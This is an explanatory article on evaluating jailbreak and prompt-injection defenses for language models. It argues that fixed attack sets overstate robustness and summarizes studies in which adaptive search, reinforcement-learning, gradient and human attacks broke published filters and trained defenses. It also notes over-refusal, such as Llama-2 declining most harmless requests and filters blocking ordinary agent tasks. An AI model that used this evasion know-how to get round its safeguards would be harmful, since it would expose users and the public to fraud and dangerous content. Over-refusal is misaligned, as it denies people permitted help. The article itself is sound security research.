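# Why fixed attack sets overstate jailbreak defenses when attackers adapt

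## What jailbreak benchmarks measure

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The models discussed here are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse requests for, say, weapon recipes or help with fraud, and often add further protections. Anything added to resist jailbreaks is a defense. Researchers and companies mostly test defenses with benchmarks, which combine a list of harmful requests, a set of attacks and a rule for scoring the replies. The main result is usually a single number, the attack success rate.

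A jailbreak benchmark score can mislead because many tests use attacks chosen beforehand, which stay the same whatever the defense does, whereas a real attacker who fails will try something else. How much this matters depends on what the test counted, what kind of attacker it assumed, and when it took place.

Prompt injection is a related problem in which an attacker hides text in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly bring out content that is dangerous to the public, while injections hurt particular people through leaked data, deleted files or emails they never authorized. Injections matter most for agents, which are models that can call tools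 to send mail, move money or edit files.

### The defenses under test

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts defenses according to whether they act on the input, the system prompt, the model's training, the generation of text, or the output. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and a defense there adds text telling the model what to refuse. Safety training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests without instructions in the prompt. A filter leaves the model unchanged. It is usually a separate classifier, a program that sorts text into safe and unsafe, and it blocks a request before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user.

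Commercial products combine these defenses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes trained refusals, safety instructions in the system prompt that improved the handling of harmful requests, and classifiers for high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The classifiers also block some harmless work. A defense's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it wrongly blocks, and any defense can look strong if nobody reports that rate.

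Because defenses are stacked in layers, a jailbreak score means little unless readers know which layers were on. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, cover the main model without the classifiers that protect it in production, so they measure one layer of the product's defenses.

### One run, from request to score

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that compiles 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories and archives the results of different attacks that try to elicit them. One archived run shows how a test works. The goal was to have Vicuna, an open model of the time, write a phishing email, which is a fraudulent email meant to collect passwords. The attack was an automated method called PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, reads the target's reply and rewrites again. PAIR sent 30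 queries and, according to the log, needed five to jailbreak Vicuna. Vicuna wrote the email, and a third model, acting as judge, compared the reply with the original goal and marked the run as a success.

The attack success rate is the share of the 100 behaviors for which the attack succeeds. PAIR's rate was 69 percent on Vicuna, with an average of 34 queries, and 0 percent on Meta's Llama-2.

HarmBench, which appeared a few weeks earlier, is larger, with 510 behaviors, of which 110 involve images. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses, and they write the score as a formula:

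ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the harmful behavior, g is the attack method, f is the model under attack, and x₁ to x_N are the attack inputs that g produced for that behavior. The judge c returns 1 if the model's reply shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the share of attempts that succeed. If a behavior instead counts as a success when any one of its attempts works, the average over behaviors can be far higher for the same model and attacks.

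Small choices in testing and scoring can change a benchmark's results considerably. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of reply a tester allows can shift the attack success rate by up to 30 percent, so they fixed it at 512 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). They also count a reply as a success if it is a clear attempt to help, even if it contains code that would not run. The success rate would be lower if a benchmark counted only usable help.

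The judge also makes mistakes. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 jailbreak attempts, added 100 harmless examples, and compared six automatic judges with the human labels. A simple rule that looks for refusal phrases matched the human labels 56 percent of the time. The best judge, Llama-3-70B, matched them 90.7 percent of the time. Its error rate of about 9 percent is large compared with a difference of a few points between two defenses.

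JailbreakBench also pairs each harmful behavior with a harmless one on the same topic. Llama-2 refused more than 60 percent of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9 percent. Some of those requests are borderline, but Llama-2's high refusal rate makes its perfect score against PAIR look less impressive.

### What AgentDojo tests instead

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated workplaces (an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank). It has 97 ordinary tasks for an agent to carry out, such as paying a bill. These are paired with attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger, to make 629 security cases. The injected text is placed where an outsider could plausibly have put it.

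A short program decides the outcome by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a judge model because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

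The mix of test cases affects the score. One defense has the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted text, which reduced the attack success rate to 7.5 percent. It does well partly because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacker's goals require writing or sending. In 17 percent of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the defense could not prevent it.

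### Fixed sets, generic algorithms and adaptive attackers

A fixed, or static, attack set is a list of attacks chosen before the test and not changed in response to the defense. Chao and colleagues used this approach to compare defenses in JailbreakBench. They took the attack strings that had worked on each undefended model and replayed them against the same model with a defense added. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that pushes the model toward compliance, and the strings it finds tend to look like gibberish. One defense, a perplexity filter, rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. On Vicuna, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 80 percent to 3 percent. An attacker who knew about the filter would have looked for readable strings, and Chao and colleagues say that replayed attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case.

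Running a generic attack algorithm takes more effort than replaying a fixed attack set. The algorithm runs a new search against the defended model, but the tester doesn't adapt it to the defense. GCG in its usual configuration makes about 256,000 queries per behavior, and the search can still fail if it doesn't account for a filter in front of the model.

An adaptive attacker revises its attacks based on how the defense works or responds. The attacker can be a person, a search program or a language model trained for the job. Nasr and colleagues describe a common loop in which the attacker proposes attacks, scores them against the defended system, keeps the best, and uses the results to revise the next proposals. They used such loops to break 12 published defenses, most with success rates above 90 percent.

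Some authors use "adaptive" more loosely. Debenedetti and colleagues apply it to an attack in AgentDojo that uses whichever of four prewritten injections works best in each case. By the definition above, this is a fixed set, because all four injections were written before the test. The scoring is just more generous, since the attack succeeds on a case if any of the four does.

It would also be unfair to blame the benchmarks for fixed attack sets, because they were designed to allow new attacks. HarmBench fixes the harmful behaviors but lets each attack method generate its own inputs. Chao and colleagues standardized the scoring but deliberately left the attacks open because they expected attacks to differ from defense to defense. AgentDojo's designers wrote that a static benchmark would be of limited use, and they included general-purpose attacks for others to improve on. The attack set becomes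 fixed when a later team uses only the ready-made attacks.

### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. At the middle level, the attacker can only send queries, but receives the model's scores for the possible next words as well as the text. At the lowest level, the attacker can send queries but receives only the text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, and an ordinary chatbot user has the lowest level of access.

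A long-standing rule in computer security, usually traced to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, is to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The design will leak sooner or later, so security should depend on a secret key. Nasr and colleagues adopt this rule and also give their attacker plenty of computing power. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break within 24 hours is not secure in the way that encryption is.

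The benefit an attacker gets from knowing about the target varies. For one attack in AgentDojo, knowing the names of the user and the model helped mainly by preventing wrong guesses. The injection succeeded in 47.7 percent of cases when it named both correctly and 45.8 percent when it named neither, but a wrong guess at either name cut the rate to about 23 percent.

### Three numbers under one name

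"Attack success rate" can refer to success on a fixed set of attacks, within a stated attack budget, or after a defense has been in use for a stated time. The attack budget is the amount of queries, money, computing time or expert hours the attacker may use.

The first two can differ greatly even when nobody adapts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent of queries in its automated tests of indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23 percent for the previous model. Failures fell from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent, which is a large improvement. But if every attempt had the same independent 0.21 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.9979ⁿ, or 19 percent for 100 attempts and 88 percent for 1,000. Real attempts are not independent. The true figure is lower for most goals if the model's failures cluster on a few weak spots, and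 higher if the attacker learns from each failed attempt. For jailbreaks, OpenAI does report results by budget, and the model passes at a budget of n only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks.

A company or regulator would most want the third number, but HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AgentDojo don't provide it. Each gives a score as of one date, and the score could be higher or lower on another. For example, JailbreakBench includes a handwritten jailbreak template that had been the most popular on a public sharing site. It worked for 90 percent of behaviors on Vicuna and for none on OpenAI's models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was popular.

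Drift is change over time in the inputs a detector receives, whether or not the detector caused it. Some drift has nothing to do with attackers, such as when people start using a chatbot in new languages or an agent gains access to a new kind of document. Other drift occurs because attackers respond to the defense. Nasr and colleagues recall that developers in the GPT-3.5 era added short lines to the system prompt to disable certain functions, and attackers soon learned to write the opposite instruction into their own messages.

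A filter's accuracy can fall in the same way whether users' habits change on their own or attackers adapt to the filter, so the fall alone doesn't reveal the cause. It helps to know whether the same change appeared in places where no such filter was running. Retraining on recent data can catch up with users' new habits, but if attackers are adapting to the filter, they will aim their next attacks at the retrained version.

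### Why fixed sets persist, and what people use in 2026

Benchmarks reuse stored attacks largely because new ones take far more resources to produce. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce a single GCG attack against a fairly small model. At that rate, attacking all 400 of HarmBench's text behaviors would take more than 130 hours for one model and one method, while replaying 400 stored attacks takes 400 queries. Human attacks require even more resources, and Nasr and colleagues organized a competition with over 500 participants to collect them.

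Fixed sets also make tests repeatable, which matters because results in this field have been hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in the papers on automated attacks that preceded HarmBench, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the methods. If two defenses are tested with the same attack strings, judge and reply length, their results can at least be compared directly.

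The scores published in 2024 are out of date because they describe models such as Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4, but the benchmarks have lasted longer. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standardized benchmark. AgentDojo is also in active use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it as a suite that has grown to over 900 cases, and *StepGuard* (2026) uses it to test a guard model that checks an agent's actions before they run. Developers retire tests that have become too easy, as OpenAI did with two of its older prompt injection evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results from adaptive attackers separately from results on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote against earlier GPT models. Newer public benchmarks include adaptive attacks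 from the start.

Researchers still build new fixed attack sets. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first unaltered and then in the form of known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it, possibly because they had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues keep their attack set secret because developers can train a model on published attacks and raise its score without making it more robust. Secrecy helps prevent this, but the attacker in their test still sends only one prepared prompt per request and cannot try another after a refusal.

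## Why a fixed attack set gives too favorable a score

The score on a fixed attack set is an average over a list of attacks, but a real attacker needs only one attack that works. This mismatch alone would make the score too favorable, and fixed tests usually have other flaws as well.

### The average and the best attack

Attacks come in families, such as role-play stories, encoded requests or strings of gibberish. Let pₖ be the share of harmful goals that family k achieves against a given defense, and let wₖ be that family's share of the test, so that the weights add up to 1. The fixed score is then a weighted sum:

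S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

An attacker who can experiment gets something closer to

A = max pₖ, over every family k that the attacker's search turns up

and the search can go beyond the n families on the list.

Suppose a fixed set contains nine attack families that each succeed 1 percent of the time and omits a tenth that succeeds 60 percent of the time. The set gives a score of 1 percent however the families are weighted, but an attacker who discovers the tenth family succeeds 60 percent of the time. Even if that family is added to the set, equal weighting gives a score of (9 × 1 + 60) / 10 = 6.9 percent, which still makes the defense look decent.

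An attacker who already has the best family needs few queries to identify it. Trying each of the ten families five times takes 50 queries, and the tenth family would succeed at least once in its five tries about 99 percent of the time. Inventing that family is harder, so A depends on the attacker's skill and budget. A can also understate the danger if different families work on different goals, because an attacker can then switch between them and achieve more goals than any single family would.

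*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests defenses including PromptGuard, a filter that screens what an agent reads for injected instructions. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, behind the filter, five families of prewritten injections succeeded in 0, 0, 0.2, 20 and 31.2 percent of cases. The average is 10.3 percent, but an attacker who had seen these results would use the family that succeeded 31.2 percent of the time.

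The choice of attacks can greatly change a benchmark's average score. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called b3, built from a game in which 947 people tried to hijack simulated agents. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and the benchmark uses the best 210. On a scale from 0 to 1, those 210 attacks averaged 0.56 across models, while the weaker attacks in the public version of the data averaged 0.18.

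### Attacks that beat older models

An attack usually gets onto a list because it worked on some model at the time. Developers then read about it and patch the weakness. Sometimes they can do so before the attack is published. Bazinska and colleagues, for example, planned to contact the affected companies before releasing their attacks so that the companies could patch their models first. This is good practice, but it means a published attack may already be less effective on the day it appears.

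*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive search did far better than old disguises on the same models. The disguises, such as encoding a request, splitting it up or wrapping it in a template, succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. The study attributes the low rate to safety training, which it says has largely blocked these methods.

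Stale attacks can also make a defense look effective when the model already resists them on its own. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against prompt injection, first with AgentDojo's stock attack and then with an adaptive one. The stock attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so almost any filter in front of that model would seem to stop nearly every attack.

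The b3 ranking may contain a milder form of the same problem. The players practiced on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Bazinska and colleagues then used the players' best attacks to rank 34 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked highest, and both are newer than all seven. Bazinska and colleagues think newer models do better because these models are less likely to confuse outside instructions with their own. That is plausible, but part of the lead may exist because no player could practice on the two top models.

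### Defenses fitted to the test

Developers train most filters on known jailbreaks or injections, and others tune safety instructions against a stock of old attacks. If they test on the same attacks or close variants, the score mostly measures how well the defense handles its training examples, a problem machine learning researchers call overfitting.

Overfitting does more damage in security than elsewhere because attackers search for the inputs that a filter misses. A program overfitted to one collection of dog photographs will still recognize many other dogs, and nobody is searching for the ones it misses. According to Nasr and colleagues, defenses with reported attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

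*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tests a jailbreak detector against an attack designed to evade it. The detector, JBShield, uses a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt to compute one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak. It raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its designers calibrated it on examples of known attack families and reported an attack success rate of 0 percent in some settings. Derya and Sunar, who had full access to the model, designed an attack to jailbreak it while keeping the harmful-content score low. Keeping that one score below its threshold was enough to prevent an alarm, and the success rate reached 53.4 percent in the strongest setting.

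Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment, He and colleagues added an automated attacker's output to a model's training data, but the attacker had mostly reused two templates that worked. After training, attacks like those in the training data succeeded less often, but the success rate for one family of attacks the model had not seen rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

A developer can also fit a defense to a test without training anything. Suppose someone tries 20 wordings of a system prompt, each with a true attack success rate of 10 percent, and scores each wording on 100 attacks. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will show an attack success rate of about 5 percent on average, by luck alone. If that wording were scored again on a fresh set of attacks, the rate would return to about 10 percent on average.

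Keeping test attacks out of the training data is hard. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models train on a large part of the internet and that developers rarely publish exactly what is in the training data. An outsider therefore can't be sure that a model has never seen a published attack. Maple and colleagues kept attacks back, and the b3 team did the same with its strongest ones.

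### Many tries

Fixed tests usually send each attack once or a few times, while an attacker can keep trying. The formula applied earlier to GPT-6 Astra, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, roughly estimates the chance of at least one success in n tries, where p is the chance of success per try. If p is 1 percent, an attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and needs 69 tries for an even chance. A defense that cuts p to 0.1 percent raises that to 693 tries, about ten times as many. Whether this is enough depends on how much each query costs and whether the provider suspends accounts that keep sending suspicious requests.

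Researchers sometimes compare success rates measured with different numbers of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89 percent and GCG scored 31 percent on the same model. The higher score came from sampling 392 replies to each request and keeping the most promising one, while GCG's came from a single reply per request. Even if each reply had a 1 percent chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98 percent of the time.

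The same researchers then sent 160 requests to Llama-2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83 percent of the requests, the judge counted at least one of the 50 replies as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of these requests had scored 88 percent, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

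### Errors by the judge

A judge model's mistakes can push the score up or down. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

E(score) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. TPR, the judge's true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes. FPR, the judge's false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

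In their example, two systems are equally safe, each with a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the replies from each. But one system scores 60 percent and the other 46 percent, entirely because the judge makes different errors on each. The first score would result if the judge counted 90 percent of the successes and 30 percent of the failures as successes. The second would result if those figures were 76 and 16 percent.

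For a strong defense, false positives matter most. If the true success rate is 1 percent and the judge counts 5 percent of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is about 6 percent, and the defense looks worse than it is. Badly chosen requests have a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier study. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two.

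The score errs in the other direction when a defense resembles the judge. Rando and colleagues give the example of a defense that filters replies with the same model that later scores them. The judge then rates every reply the filter let through as harmless, so the defense gets a perfect score no matter how much harm it lets through.

Judge errors can exaggerate adaptive results too. A search that keeps whatever the judge rates highly will collect the judge's false positives along with the real successes, so part of the apparent difference between a fixed and an adaptive test may come from these errors. Nasr and colleagues guarded against this by checking all their attacks by hand. Inspecting the simulated environment, as AgentDojo does, also helps because, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes, it separates attacks that really work from tool calls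 the model made up.

### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

If an attack on the list succeeds and someone confirms that the reply is harmful, the defense has a real weakness, whatever later tests find. But a result in which every attack fails covers only the attacks on the list. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do for a defense is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

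An adaptive attacker can replay every attack in the fixed set. The best possible attacker therefore achieves at least as many goals as those attacks do, so the success rate on the fixed set is a lower bound on the worst case. This holds only if the goals and the system version are the same, the judge makes no mistakes, and the attacker has at least as many tries as the test used. The bound doesn't limit how much higher the worst case can be, so a 1 percent success rate on the fixed set is consistent with a worst case anywhere from 1 to 100 percent.

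A particular adaptive search can still score lower than a fixed set, because it may be far from the best possible attacker. It may have a small budget, start from poor ideas, or follow a rule that doesn't apply to the fixed attacks. In AutoDojo, for example, the search cannot return any of the attacks it started from. The two tests may also use different goals.

Averaging can also make adaptive attacks look weaker than prewritten ones. He and colleagues ran prewritten injections on 420 cases and adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable there, which should favor the adaptive attacks. Yet against prompt sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, six adaptive attacks averaged a 16.3 percent success rate on Qwen3-4B, while five prewritten families averaged 17.1 percent. But the strongest adaptive attack reached 27.5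 percent, compared with 25.5 percent for the strongest prewritten family. A tester who averages over adaptive attacks still overstates the defense, since a real attacker would drop the weak ones.

### Whether rankings survive

A company choosing between two filters could still use a fixed test that understates both attack success rates, as long as the filter that wins on the test also wins in practice. The order would stay the same if adaptive attackers multiplied the attack success rate against every defense by a similar factor. The order is more likely to hold when the differences are large, the rates are well above zero, and no developer has tuned a defense to the test. However, *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on adversarial robustness, lists the idea that a fixed attack suite represents safety as the most consequential of eight untested assumptions in the field. It warns that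 if the idea is false, every leaderboard ranking is valid only for its time.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on GPT-4o-mini with a stock attack and an adaptive one, and six of the 45 possible pairs of defenses changed order between the two. Four of those six pairs involved PIGuard, a filter built to recognize injections, which dropped from a tie for first place at 0 percent to sixth place at 28 percent. The three weakest defenses stayed at the bottom in the same order. CaMeL, which restricts where the data in an agent's actions may come from, stayed at 0 percent, though the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it in place. The fixed test therefore identified the poor defenses well but was unreliable near the top of the ranking, where a buyer would be choosing. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it was useless for ranking because most of the defenses tied at exactly zero.

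He and colleagues found a more extreme reversal with PIGuard. On both of their models, it had the second-lowest average attack success rate for prewritten injections but the highest for adaptive attacks, higher even than with no defense. With 40 cases per adaptive attack, small differences in rank mean little, but a drop from second-best to worst on both models is hard to explain by chance.

Adaptive tests don't give consistent results either. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters, PIGuard held out best, with attacks succeeding 71 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for the other three. They warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses. A ranking from one adaptive attack may be as specific to that attack as a ranking from a fixed list is to that list.

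*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) makes a similar point in its audit of a benchmark in which trained programs defend a simulated computer network. One defender scored −136 against the benchmark's standard attacker and −843 against another attacker, where a more negative score is worse. Three published tables rank defenders using only the standard attacker.

The best evidence for stable rankings concerns models. Bazinska and colleagues varied how they selected the attacks for b3 and found that the ranking of models held up, though attack quality made the most difference. But every version of the test used fixed attacks from the same pool of players, so the result doesn't show how the models would rank if attackers adapted to each one.

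A small change to a fixed test can change how models rank. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and placed the same injected text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Changing the placement reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, close to the half that random shuffling would produce. Moving the text from the output to the description raised the attack's success rate on Gemini-3-Flash from 8.8 to 74.6 percent but lowered it on GPT-4.1 from 54.9 to 6.8 percent. An attacker who can use both places would choose whichever works better against each model. Compared with the ranking under that attacker, the usual test, which uses only tool outputs, puts 15 of the 78 pairs in the wrong order.

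## The same defenses under fixed and adaptive attack

The static-to-adaptive gap is a defense's attack success rate under adaptive attack minus its rate on a fixed attack set, for the same goals. A tester measures it by changing only the attacker. Nasr and colleagues did this in a study in which they broke 12 published defenses. They released the study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

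### Twelve defenses, four kinds of attack

Three of the 12 defenses change the prompt. Besides prompt sandwiching, described earlier, these are Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and RPO, which adds a passage optimized to prevent harmful replies. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it still makes the same tool calls.

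Nasr and colleagues used three automated attacks and a human one. The gradient attack was GCG, the string search described earlier. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes inputs and is retrained to produce more like those that score well. The search attack keeps a pool of promising attempts and has a language model write variations on them. The human attackers were the 500-odd participants in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know whether a defense was running.

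All four types of defense did badly. With AgentDojo's stock injections, the attack success rate against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching was as low as 1 percent. The search attack raised it above 95 percent for both, and the competitors found 265 injections that beat Spotlighting and 178 that beat sandwiching. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98 percent of the time and the gradient attack 96 percent. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96 percent. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. PIGuard did best among the filters, with an attack success rate of 71 percent.

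Keeping MELON's design secret helped little. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON in 76 percent of cases when the attacker didn't know how it works, and in 95 percent when the attacker had full knowledge. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one it was given, with more than 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

Spotlighting's 1 percent depends heavily on the underlying model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stock injection succeeded 30 percent of the time with no defense and 28 percent with Spotlighting, so the defense was already doing almost nothing there in the fixed test. The 1 percent comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, where the stock injection succeeded only 5 percent of the time without Spotlighting when Nasr and colleagues reran it. The search attack succeeded 99 percent of the time against Spotlighting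 on both models.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is also large without a defense. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack success rate rose from 30 percent with the stock injection to 100 percent with the search attack, and on undefended GPT-5 Mini it rose from 0 to 75 percent. The gap for a defended model is therefore a poor measure of what the defense contributes. Comparing adaptive success rates with and without the defense is a better one. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the adaptive success rate from 100 to 99 percent, and PIGuard lowered it to 71 percent. But with PIGuard the agent completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent, so some of that protection came from blocking useful work.

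GPT-5 Mini is a partial exception to the general failure of these defenses. Spotlighting cut the adaptive score on this model from 75 to 47 percent, and PIGuard cut it to 49 percent. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break these combinations too. That is plausible given how much their search varies from run to run, but they didn't test it.

They also compared the search attack with the human competitors on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defense. The search succeeded in 69 percent of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the search ran once, so these results don't quite compare human skill with machine skill. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

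Most individual human attempts failed. In one scenario with GPT-5 Mini and prompt sandwiching, only 0.2 percent of submissions worked. A tester who reported that figure would make the system look very safe, although the competitors broke it.

### How much help the attackers had

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers more resources than many real attackers have. For each case in the reinforcement learning attack, they ran 32 sessions of five attempts each and kept retraining the attacking model on the results. They defend this choice by saying they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how many resources it takes to break.

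The search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries it was allowed per case. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 queries with no defense and between 14 and 46 with a defense. Those medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate how much PIGuard slowed the attacker.

Testing that stops too early can miss a weakness completely. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defenses that relied on a model's own judgment lasted 247 to 277 rounds of adaptive attack before collapsing, so a tester who stopped after 200 rounds would not have seen them fail.

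*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, which also show the effect of budget. An adaptive attacker who planted injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would be about 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with a hundred. Extra attempts helped less than that, probably because some cases are much harder than others.

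The feedback the attacks received is a more serious objection than their budget. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their search received each filter's verdict and confidence score. Their reinforcement learning attacks on jailbreak defenses used the probabilities that the model assigned to the words the attacker wanted. Someone who hides an injection in an email would normally see none of this. Nasr and colleagues point out that their human competitors succeeded with limited information, but they could still watch the agent work, and a stranger sending an email can't.

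Ma and colleagues address this objection more directly. The attacker in AutoDojo doesn't know which defense is running or what the user asked for, and learns only how many of its injections succeeded. They argue that a real attacker could learn this number too, for example by trying to redirect payments to their own account and counting the ones that arrive. Even with this little feedback and a small budget, the attacker in AutoDojo reached the 28 percent against PIGuard mentioned earlier.

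That is far below the 71 percent that Nasr and colleagues reached on Gemini 2.5 Pro using the filter's scores. The models and cases differ, so feedback may explain only part of the gap. An attacker who gets no feedback can also practice on a copy of the filter. Of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, only Model Armor is proprietary.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues also chose the attack they thought most likely to work. A real attacker would choose too, though this would be unfair in a contest between defenses. They argue that a defense isn't robust if any adaptive attack breaks it.

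Research on image classifiers supports this point. Attackers make small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it, and many defenses once scored well against fixed attacks. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many of these defenses failed when the attack took account of how they worked. Adaptive testing then became more common, but Ma and colleagues recount that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defenses that had already gone through some form of it. A standard "adaptive" attack can therefore miss a weakness that an attack built for the particular defense would find.

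Algorithms that need little compute can find attacks on image models better than any person could. But Nasr and colleagues note that expert humans still routinely outdo algorithms at attacking language models, so a good test is harder to automate. Ma and colleagues object that people often helped create the attacks in the earlier study, which makes it hard to repeat.

### Learning from failure, or just trying again

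Part of the gap might come from repeated attempts alone, and part from what the attacker learns between them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the two effects. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another break a rule, such as by revealing a password or approving a paper based on forged reviews. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the earlier replies, while the defending model remembers nothing from previous rounds.

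Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender in 945 contests overall. After one round, the attack success rate was 0 percent against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0 percent against Gemini. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9 percent against Opus, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini, and still rising. Jain and colleagues' ICML conference summary gives a slightly higher range, 8.3 to 19.0 percent. The first-round results show what a tester would find with a single attempt, though they don't come from a fixed attack set, since the attacker writes a new attack for each contest.

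Jain and colleagues then gave two attackers the same limit of 15 attempts in three of the scenarios. Only one attacker could see its earlier attempts and the replies. It won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none. The sample is small, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the attacker's success in these scenarios came from learning from its failed attempts.

They also replayed the input sequences from 62 successful contests three times against each of the three models. The replays worked 67.2 percent of the time against the model they had originally beaten, but only 11.8 percent of the time against the other two. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A stored attack set that is a fair test of one model can therefore be very easy for another.

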